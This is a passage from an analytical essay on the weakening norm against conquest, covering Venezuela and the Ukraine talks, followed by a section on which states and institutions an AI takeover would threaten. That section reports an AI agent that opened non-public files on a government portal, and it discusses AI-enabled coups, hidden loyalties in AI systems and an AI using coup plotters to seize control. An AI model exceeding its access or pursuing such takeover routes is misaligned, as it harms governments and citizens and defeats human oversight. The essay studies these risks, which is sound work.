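Hathaway and Shapiro, who date the end of lawful conquest to 1928, see threats like these as a challenge to the whole ban on aggressive war. Their 2025 essay *Might Unmakes Right* is subtitled "The Catastrophic Collapse of Norms Against the Use of Force". The events of January 2026 seem to fall short of a collapse, since the threatened countries resisted and the president backed down. But Denmark had allies with large economies, and a poorer country facing the same demand might have had to negotiate.

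### The seizure of Venezuela's president

On 3 January 2026 American forces attacked targets in and around Caracas, captured President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York to face drug charges. Trump said the United States would "run" Venezuela for a time, but Maduro's vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over with most of the old government still in place.

The operation was a use of force against Venezuela's political independence. It was neither conquest nor annexation, and it was only a partial regime change because the ruling party stayed in office. It also did not meet Fazal's definition of state death, because Venezuela never formally handed over control of its foreign policy, however much the new leadership had to defer to Washington.

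Brazil, Mexico, Colombia and several others condemned the attack, as did Russia and China. Argentina's president welcomed it, and most European governments called for respect for international law without directly accusing the United States of breaking it. The mild European response suggests that the ban on force has weakened somewhat, but it is much weaker evidence about the ban on taking territory. The United States did something similar in December 1989, when it invaded Panama and put its ruler, Manuel Noriega, on trial in Florida. A year later, the rule against conquest was still strong enough to unite a coalition behind Kuwait.

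### Where the Ukraine negotiations stand

In early December 2026 Russia and Ukraine had not agreed on a ceasefire line or on who would own the land behind it. Russia held about 19 percent of Ukraine, including Crimea, according to Gândul's *Zelenski îi propune lui Vladimir Putin o încetare imediată a focului*. President Volodymyr Zelensky said on 29 November that Ukraine would stop on the current front line but would not formally recognize any annexation. He called this a "very big compromise", according to Yeni Şafak's *Zelenskyy says Ukraine ready for ceasefire along current front line*.

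Russia wants both more land and recognition. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom (2026) reports that at the end of November Lavrov restated the conditions Putin set in June 2024. Ukraine would have to withdraw from all four regions, stay out of NATO and accept the "territorial realities", including Crimea. The West would have to lift its sanctions.

The main territorial dispute is over the part of the Donbas that Russia has failed to capture. The Moscow Times' Russian service (2026) puts this area at about 5,200 square kilometres, less than 1 percent of Ukraine. It also reports that Ukraine rejected an American suggestion to redraw the boundaries of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions, which might have let Russia claim all of the Donbas while taking less land.

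American proposals changed during the autumn. Under the plan reported in October, there would be a demilitarized zone in the Donbas, and Ukraine would give up its bid to join NATO in return for investment and European Union membership, according to Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026). At talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November, American negotiators asked whether Ukraine would leave the Donbas if it could join NATO. Zelensky refused to give up territory voluntarily, but said he could put a full settlement with security guarantees to a referendum.

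Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law and one of his negotiators, described two options on 25 November. According to UA.News' *The U.S. Is Discussing Two Options for Ending the War with Russia*, they are freezing the front line and then negotiating a peace agreement, or exchanging the Donbas for NATO membership. Russia's deputy foreign minister ruled out even "quasi-membership" of NATO, and Lavrov objected to a freeze because Europe would still not recognize the four regions as Russian, according to the pro-government Russian outlet Ukraina.ru (2026).

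Kushner said on 2 December that the United States and Europe were drafting proposals to send to Russia, according to the Russian outlet Inforos (2026). The Kremlin had no firm date for another round of talks.

### Leaving land under Russian control and ceding it

Outlook India points out that no public document specifies whether "leaving" the Donbas would mean a military withdrawal, a demilitarized zone or recognition of Russian sovereignty. These are very different in law. A ceasefire settles where each army stands, whereas a cession is a treaty in which one state transfers territory to another.

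| Arrangement | Who would hold the land | Who would own it |
|---|---|---|
| Ceasefire on the current line | Russia, up to the front | Ukraine |
| Ukrainian withdrawal from the rest of the Donbas, without recognition | Russia, or neither army if the area is demilitarized | Ukraine |
| American recognition without Ukraine's consent | Russia | Ukraine, for every state that does not follow the United States |
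| Ukrainian treaty of cession | Russia | Russia, if the treaty is valid |

As long as Mariupol legally belongs to Ukraine, governments have a legal reason to keep sanctions on trade with the area, and if a foreign company buys a seized factory there, the former owner may be able to sue the company in a European court. If Ukraine ceded the city, it would be harder to keep the sanctions or to sue. Ukraine would also lose the right to retake the land, and would itself be breaking the rule if its army crossed the new border.

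A cession of Ukrainian territory to Russia might not be valid. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would make it void if Russia obtained it by unlawful force, and in Rasmussen's view even the Security Council could not make it valid. Ukraine's constitution requires a national referendum on any change of territory and bars amendments that violate the country's territorial integrity.

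A peace brokered around the current front would not by itself prove that international law has collapsed, although an article in the German foreign-policy journal IP Quarterly argues that any such peace should count as proof. Turkey has occupied northern Cyprus for half a century, and the occupation is still unlawful. Still, temporary lines do become entrenched, and an article in Just Security warns that negotiators must not let a ceasefire line pass for a permanent border.

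Lavrov's objection to a freeze is some of the best evidence that recognition still has value. Russia already holds most of what it claims. If control automatically gave Russia ownership, it would have little reason to insist that Ukraine and Europe sign anything.

### Fazal's argument about small violations

Fazal argues in *Conquest Is Back* that "nibbling" at countries by seizing parts of their territory may damage the norm more than trying to take them whole. An attempt to take an entire state is so plainly illegal that other governments feel they have to respond. They can let a smaller seizure pass, and the next aggressor then expects the same treatment. She thinks the weak response to Russia's seizure of Crimea may have helped lead to the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

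In support, she argues that if Russia had attacked only the Donbas in 2022, it might have ended up with much the same land but would probably have met less resistance from the rest of the world. The norm would then have eroded more slowly but more surely.

Fazal thinks Russian gains would do limited harm if they were left as a frozen conflict, as in Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which Russia controls but most countries regard as Georgian. She thinks a transfer with international recognition would be worse, especially if the United States approved it. Adevărul's *Trimisul lui Trump vorbește despre posibile concesii teritoriale ale Ucrainei* quotes Kushner as saying that most of Europe's borders have changed through wars, peace agreements or compromises. That is true, but he treats forcible change as ordinary, and he represents the country that did most to enforce the norm.

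Small seizures continued throughout the post-war decades, yet the conquest of whole states remained extremely rare. This is a problem for Fazal's argument, because if small violations wore the norm away, they should have done so long ago. She could answer that most of the places seized were tiny, whereas Crimea was large and populous. In that case the damage comes from large seizures that go mostly unpunished, and an occupied reef matters much less than "Death by a Thousand Cuts", her title for this part of the essay, suggests.

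The muted response to Azerbaijan's 2023 takeover of Nagorno-Karabakh, one of her recent examples, is also poor evidence about the territorial integrity norm. The takeover caused nearly all the Armenians there to flee, but it took place inside Azerbaijan's own borders.

She is more convincing about where the norm is likely to be challenged next. She names Taiwan, Western Sahara and the Palestinian territories, which many governments do not recognize as states, so an attacker can describe them as exceptions. She also expects buffer states such as Mongolia, which lies between Russia and China, to be at risk again eventually if the norm keeps eroding.

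### The case for recognizing a new border

Peter Slezkine and Joshua Shifrinson (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *The Price of Peace in Ukraine*. They argue that the norm against conquest was never consistently enforced and that many conquests took place without the international order collapsing. They propose an international border close to the final front line. Ukraine would give up its legal claim to the land beyond that border, and Russia would give up its claim to the parts of the four regions that it does not hold.

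Altman found that successful conquests were more frequent for much of the post-war period than in the 1930s and 1940s. This is a raw count, which doesn't account for the size of the territory taken or the growing number of states. It shows that enforcement was patchy, but the rule may still have deterred governments from attempting other seizures.

Their second argument is that non-recognition achieves little. Refusing to recognize the annexation of Crimea did not stop Putin from invading Ukraine in 2022, and they think governments decide on war based on local costs and interests, regardless of legal precedents elsewhere. They add that for fifty years the West refused to recognize the Soviet annexation of the three Baltic states but accepted the other twelve republics as Soviet, yet all fifteen became independent in 1991. Providence (2025), an American magazine on religion and foreign policy,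 uses the Baltic precedent to argue for refusing recognition, for generations if necessary.

Slezkine and Shifrinson are right that non-recognition did not free the Baltic states, but they go too far in saying that the policy "produced no results". It let the three countries resume their old statehood in 1991, several months before the Soviet Union dissolved. East Timor, another of their examples, also weakens their argument. Because the UN never accepted Indonesia's annexation, Portugal still had the legal standing to negotiate the 1999 vote that led to independence.

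Their case is most persuasive on what Ukraine might gain. An agreed border would make it easier to say who had broken the peace, so Western governments could commit in advance to restoring sanctions. Both armies could pull back, investors would face less legal risk, and joining the European Union would become simpler. Russia's partners might be less willing to support a new attack across a line they had recognized. *The Vanishing Peace* finds that neighbours with settled borders fight less, which gives this some support.

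*A More Perfect Peace*, from the US Army War College, suggests that giving up Crimea and the Donbas might serve Ukraine's interests, and that Ukraine joining NATO might serve Russia's. The American idea of November 2026 closely resembles this exchange.

One objection is that Russia had already promised to respect Ukraine's recognized border, in 1994 and again in a 1997 friendship treaty, and later invaded. Zelensky has warned that Putin might "go further" if Ukraine gave land for peace. Slezkine and Shifrinson could reply that the new line would match what each army holds and would come with guarantees from both sides' partners. But most of the protection would then come from the guarantees and Ukraine's own army, and Ukraine could seek both without ceding land. The plan also depends on Russia accepting less than it claims, which it has so far refused to do.

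Their argument is about Ukraine and Fazal's is mainly about other countries, so both could be partly right. A recognized border might make Ukraine somewhat safer but also make conquest more tempting elsewhere. It is hard to know how large the second effect would be. Other governments will also have noticed that Russia fought for years and lost enormous numbers of lives for gains far smaller than it wanted.

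### A rule that changes in application

Goettlich thinks governments are more likely to change how they apply the rule than to abandon it, since nineteenth-century empires followed a selective version among themselves. The absolute ban of 1970 is only one possible form of restraint on conquest.

Some recent cases suggest that the rule is being applied more selectively. The United States has recognized annexations by two of its partners, Israel and Morocco, while still treating most other borders as fixed. Russia denies that Ukraine is a proper state, and China says that Taiwan is an internal matter. In each case, the government accepts the rule for countries it considers full members of international society but disputes whether the victim is one.

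Fazal imagines another version of a weakened norm, in which China first absorbs Taiwan and secures its maritime claims, then punishes conquest by others in its region because disorder would hurt its interests. She thinks any watered-down norm would lead to more conflict over land. Large states could tolerate such a norm fairly easily. Countries whose statehood or borders a powerful neighbour already disputes would lose the most, since they would need a patron to get the protection that the 1970 Declaration promises to every state.

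## Which states and institutions an AI takeover would threaten most

In an AI takeover, an AI system or people who rely on one seize decisive political control. A state with a large lead in AI could subdue other states. A small group could stage an AI-enabled coup against its own government. Or an AI system could itself gain control, so that no person could overrule it.

The data on state death cover only conquest by states, so they apply to coups or AI systems only by analogy. Even for conquest by a state with a technological lead, they are a rough guide, because the widest technological gaps since 1816 were between European empires and the African and Asian states they conquered, and the standard list omits most of those states.

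### Domination by a leading state

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes two degrees of military advantage that AI might bring. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries, perhaps by disabling their infrastructure, but could not prevent nuclear retaliation. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also neutralize their nuclear weapons, for example by locating their missile submarines. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so subnuclear dominance alone would leave most countries exposed unless a nuclear power was willing to defend them.

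A leading state might not need to use force. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a deliberately speculative essay, considers whether a country could become dominant just by growing faster than everyone else, without breaking any international norm. Economies of different sizes have usually grown at broadly similar rates, which keeps their relative sizes stable. If AI and robots could do all kinds of work, a country could turn its output into more labour and that labour into more output, and its growth rate might rise as its economy expanded. In the essay's simplest model, output in year *t* is

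Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so the larger economy always grows faster.

Suppose that country A starts with 60 percent of world output and grows at 3 percent a year, while the rest of the world starts with 40 percent and grows at 2 percent. If each growth rate then rises in proportion to output, A's share reaches 69 percent after 20 years, 86 percent after 30 and 98 percent after 33. The rest of the world produces more than it did at the start, but its share of the total has fallen to about 2 percent.

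The model treats each economy as self-contained, but countries that trade with one another should be counted as a single economy. A country with a quarter of world output, roughly the American share, therefore could not outgrow all the others if they traded with one another. It would first need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks this is plausible because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and it estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. An eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, gives roughly that share.

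The leader would also depend on foreign suppliers such as ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, which would leave the leader's share unchanged.

Copying is a more serious obstacle. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American AI companies would compete to sell their services to them. If American AI systems taught German workers to build better robots in German factories, the robots and much of the know-how would be in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to bar its own companies from many profitable sales. Forethought concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop copying. It also acknowledges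 that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth significantly.

A reader's comment on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* goes further, claiming that even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone else unless other countries attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo. But a country visibly on its way to dominance would give others good reason to do both.

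A country that fell far behind in AI would keep its borders and its foreign ministry, so it would still be alive by Fazal's definition, even if it had little choice about following the leader. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrializing countries pulled ahead of the rest, and says the Trump administration is laying the groundwork for American AI dominance. The comparison should worry other countries, because the industrial powers later conquered many of the states that fell behind.

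### What the norm against conquest could restrain

The norm against conquest works through the reactions of other governments, so it restrains an actor that needs their recognition and trade, or that fears war. A leading AI state would at first need foreign chips, materials and customers. If it became self-sufficient and could defend itself against any coalition, other governments' reactions would matter much less to it.

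The norm against conquest does not cover people who seize their own government, since no border moves. The African Union suspends members after coups, and foreign governments can withhold aid. But the officers who took power in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger between 2020 and 2023 stayed in power despite such penalties, even though their countries were poor and depended heavily on outsiders. A junta in Washington or Beijing would have less to fear from these penalties.

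An AI system might not care whether states recognized its conquests, but it would need electricity, chips and data centres, and people to maintain them until robots could. Governments acting together could cut off these supplies, which would work more like a blockade than a refusal of recognition. They would have to act before the system controlled them.

Anyone who wanted recognition could get it by ruling through an existing government. Whoever controls a government also controls its foreign reserves, its treaties and usually its seat at the United Nations. The British East India Company ruled this way in Bengal, where in 1765 it took over collecting the province's taxes but left the local ruler, the nawab, on his throne. Fazal argues that the norm against conquest has encouraged governments to replace foreign regimes instead of annexing land. By the same reasoning, the norm might encourage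 a takeover that leaves borders unchanged.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a future in which states could lose control to AI without being conquered. Citizens still vote and politicians still hold office, but the politicians rely on AI systems to tell them which laws to pass, write those laws and explain what they mean. No state would have formally given up its foreign policy to another, so there would be no state deaths under Fazal's formal test. It would be more useful here to ask who was actually in charge, as Singer and Small did with Manchukuo.

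AI could also weaken the practical obstacles to conquest. In the earlier example based on Coe and Markowitz's argument, an occupation cost a rich country $20 billion a year and brought in $8 billion from oil. If machines could do the soldiers' work at a fifth of the cost, the occupation would cost $4 billion and be profitable. AI surveillance might make it harder to organize the nationalist resistance that has helped dead states return. This is speculation, and cheap machines could help a defender as much as an invader.

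### Whether chip-producing countries are buffers

Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building large data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues expect access to AI chips to become a basis of national power, much as uranium was in the nuclear age. If they are right, the United States and China may each fear that the other will gain control of these countries. Fazal argues that a similar fear between rivals explains why buffer states died more often than other states.

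None of these countries meets her definition, because she excluded rivals separated by an ocean. Her statistics therefore don't measure the danger these countries face, and only her reasoning might apply to them.

Taiwan seems to be the best example, but China claimed the island decades before it had a chip industry, so the territorial dispute explains the danger at least as well as the fear that the United States will take control first. Invading Taiwan for its chip plants would also be a bad risk. Brooks's argument about dispersed production applies especially well to chipmaking, because a conqueror could capture the plants intact and still be unable to keep them running without foreign machines and spare parts.

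The Netherlands shows how a great power can get what it wants without conquest. Under pressure from its American ally, but with no threat of military force, the Dutch government has since 2019 refused to let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China.

Computing capacity is also less tied to a place than the roads and river crossings that made older buffers valuable. An American company can use a data centre in Abu Dhabi from California, and can move its work elsewhere if the region becomes dangerous. An invader who seized the data centre would get chips that newer ones would outperform within a few years, and perhaps no useful software. Chip plants take years to build and are harder to replace, so location matters much more for Taiwan than for the Gulf states.

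A rival that fears losing the chip plants can also destroy them. In the earlier game between rivals A and B, holding back gave A an average payoff of 3(1 − *p*) and seizing the buffer gave 2 − *p*, where *p* was the chance that B would seize it. Suppose A can instead wreck the plants for a payoff of 1.6, whatever B does. A then does best by holding back when *p* is below about 0.47 and by wrecking the plants when *p* is higher, so seizing the buffer is never its best choice.

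Sabotage would leave Taiwan independent but could ruin its most important industry. Hendrycks and colleagues want the United States to make more advanced chips at home, partly because of the risks around Taiwan. Domestic production would make a Chinese takeover of Taiwan less alarming to Washington, but might also make Washington less willing to defend the island.

### The race between the United States and China

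Rivals' fear of each other's next move may be more dangerous in the race to build AI than in the countries that lie between them. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and the American research organization RAND, predicts that this race will intensify as developers approach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. RAND also compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country speeds up for fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive advantage.

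An invented example shows what could change this. Suppose that winning the race alone is worth 5 to a country, mutual restraint is worth 3, racing against each other is worth 1, and being left behind is worth 0. Each country should then race whatever the other does. Now add a probability *r* that racing leads to a loss of control over AI, which would cost both countries 10. Racing alone is worth

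5(1 − *r*) − 10*r* = 5 − 15*r*,

which is less than 3 once *r* exceeds about 13 percent. Above that level, a country that expects restraint from its rival should also hold back, as in the stag hunt. If it expects the rival to race, it should still race, provided that a second racer does not add to the danger.

Root (2026) similarly finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that shared risks such as misuse and misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers did not intend) could create conditions for cooperation. But officials have to believe the risk is high. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control to avoid falling behind.

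"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes deterrence by sabotage, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, by cyberattack if possible and by striking its data centres if necessary. The paper argues that this threat already exists, because large data centres are hard to hide or protect. If so, the leading states' AI projects are more likely targets than the countries that lie between those states.

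*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues against sabotage because it would probably only delay AI progress and could start a military conflict. If data centres became resistant to cyberattack, deterrence would depend on missiles alone, which the paper argues would be dangerously unstable.

### The conquistadors as a precedent

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses the Spanish conquests in the Americas to argue that a small group can take over much larger societies without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. His 2020 essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* describes the final assault on the Aztec capital in May 1521. Hernán Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

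Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important ally, joined him to defeat the Aztecs, who were already its enemy. An AI system, or a company that controlled one, might find human partners for the same reason. Each partner would be focused on its current rival and might not ask who would be in charge afterwards.

Critics answer that the Spanish conquests in the Americas owed much to smallpox, which killed Aztec soldiers and commanders. Kokotajlo's third case is the Portuguese admiral Afonso de Albuquerque, who succeeded in the Indian Ocean without help from disease. But Afonso mostly captured trading ports, a much smaller achievement than overthrowing an empire. The three cases also leave out failures such as Pánfilo de Narváez's 1528 march into Florida, which only four of about 300 men survived.

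Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. He later said in a talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, that further reading had not changed his overall opinion.

The conquests suggest that centralized power can be a weakness. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in November 1532 with fewer than 200 men, and for months afterwards the emperor's subjects obeyed the orders he gave as a prisoner. The Mapuche, in what is now southern Chile, had no single ruler to capture, and they kept much of their land independent until the 1880s. Distance and terrain also helped them, so the comparison is only suggestive.

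### Losing a government from within

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that AI could remove the need for human cooperation in seizing power. A coup has always needed many people to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991 an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed. In December 2024, South Korean soldiers sent to the National Assembly under martial law mostly avoided using force against its members, who voted to end martial law within hours. If AI systems did the work of soldiers and officials, their instructions would determine whether they refused.

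The danger would be greatest if the AI systems obeyed a head of government or company executive instead of the law. Someone who helped build them could give them a secret loyalty, which might stay hidden after other institutions began using them. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan a coup.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how citizens could lose control of their government without anyone plotting to take it from them. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, which gives even autocrats some reason to look after them. States that depend on oil revenue often pay less attention to their citizens, and a state that depended on taxes from AI companies might do the same. Competition with other states would push governments to give AI more of the work that people do in offices and armies.

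*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this and similar scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. Mass unemployment or political unrest could interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues think AI might help governments predict and suppress unrest, but only if the technology arrives before the unrest.

A coup could also end with an AI system in control. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. If the AI had aims of its own, the plotters would have given it the opportunity to take over. A government's protections against a human coup, such as preventing any one person from commanding its AI systems, may therefore also help protect it against an AI takeover.

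### Comparing exposure

Four questions help compare how exposed different institutions are. No data exist to calculate the answers from, so the answers below are judgments.

| | Would control of it bring control of others? | Could someone take it without open force? | Would outsiders defend it? | Could the loss be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments and military commands of leading AI states | Yes, many | From within, yes | Few would be able to | Probably not |
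| Leading AI companies | Possibly, through their customers | Yes | Their home government, if it noticed in time | Perhaps, early on |
| Small states dependent on foreign AI | Rarely | Yes, through their supplier | Sometimes | Often, with outside help |
| International bodies | Very little | Yes, through members or staff | Their members | Yes, while enough members are free |

The United States and China are the leading states in AI. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, about 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organizations and 32 percent for American ones. Both countries' size and nuclear weapons make a conventional invasion unlikely but would do little to stop a takeover from inside. If a takeover succeeded, the same weapons would deter anyone who wanted to reverse it. Kuwait regained its independence because a stronger coalition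 expelled Iraq, and the Baltic states regained theirs because Soviet power weakened. If the strongest state fell, there might be no one able to rescue it and no reason for its new rulers to weaken.

AI companies are smaller than states and probably easier to take over. A few executives or engineers might be enough to do it, and a hidden loyalty in one company's systems could reach every government and army that used them. Forethought also considers whether a company could outgrow the rest of the world. A company that began with $1 trillion of factories and robots and doubled them every month for nine months would have $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world's estimated $400 trillion. Forethought thinks this unlikely, partly because it estimates that such equipment would take about a year to double soon after AGI, though a later note calls faster growth more plausible. A company's home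 government could also use courts and police to stop it, unless the government had come to depend on the company for defence.

Small states that depend on foreign AI are exposed because a supplier could cut off the service, alter the advice it gives or read what officials type into it. But controlling one small state would rarely bring control of others, and the state could recover if it still had its own records and trained staff and could find another supplier.

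Even a rich government may not know what a foreign AI system is doing on its networks. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). The company did not notify the government until 10 September (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026), and investigators are examining why the government's own systems missed the breach. The portal held no sensitive data, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The incident suggests that a government could be slow to notice an attempted AI takeover, though it is poor evidence that such an attempt could succeed.

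International bodies have little that an AI would need for a takeover. The United Nations has no army of its own, and its Security Council cannot authorize force if a permanent member objects. Its main value to a new ruler would be the legitimacy it can give. The greater danger is that these bodies would survive but lose their influence. The League of Nations, for example, formally existed until April 1946, years after Germany had overrun much of Europe.

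### Whether weak states would fall first

The colonial conquests of the nineteenth century support the view that weak states would fall first. The Policy Center for the New South expects AI to widen the gaps between three groups: the United States and China, a few other fast adopters, and the rest of the world. A leading state that wanted to dominate others would probably begin with countries without powerful allies.

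But there is only limited statistical evidence that weakness is the main danger. Neither Fazal nor Lemke found clear evidence that stronger states were safer. Most of today's weak states also have the international recognition that many victims of colonial conquest lacked. A leading state could get much of what it wanted from them through trade and technology, without having to rule them.

Leading states and their AI companies seem the most exposed to takeovers from within. These states have more of what would be useful in an AI-enabled coup or to a misaligned system, including the most capable AI, the largest data centres and the strongest armies. They are also likely to hand more government and military work to AI because they are competing with each other.

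A weak state could still be useful to someone trying to take over a stronger one. The East India Company used Bengal's taxes to pay for further wars in India, fought largely by Indian soldiers. A company or an AI system might similarly use a compliant small state to get data centres, money or legal protection. Such a state would matter most if the company or AI system could not yet control its home government.

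The two views also conflict less than they seem to, because a small state can lose its independence when someone seizes the country that supplies its AI. Suppose that a dependent state has a 0.5 percent yearly chance of being taken over directly and a 1 percent chance of losing its independence through a takeover of its supplier. Its total risk is about 1.5 percent a year, two-thirds of which comes from the risk to its supplier. A coup in the supplier country could put fifty dependent states under new control on the same day without an army crossing any of their borders.
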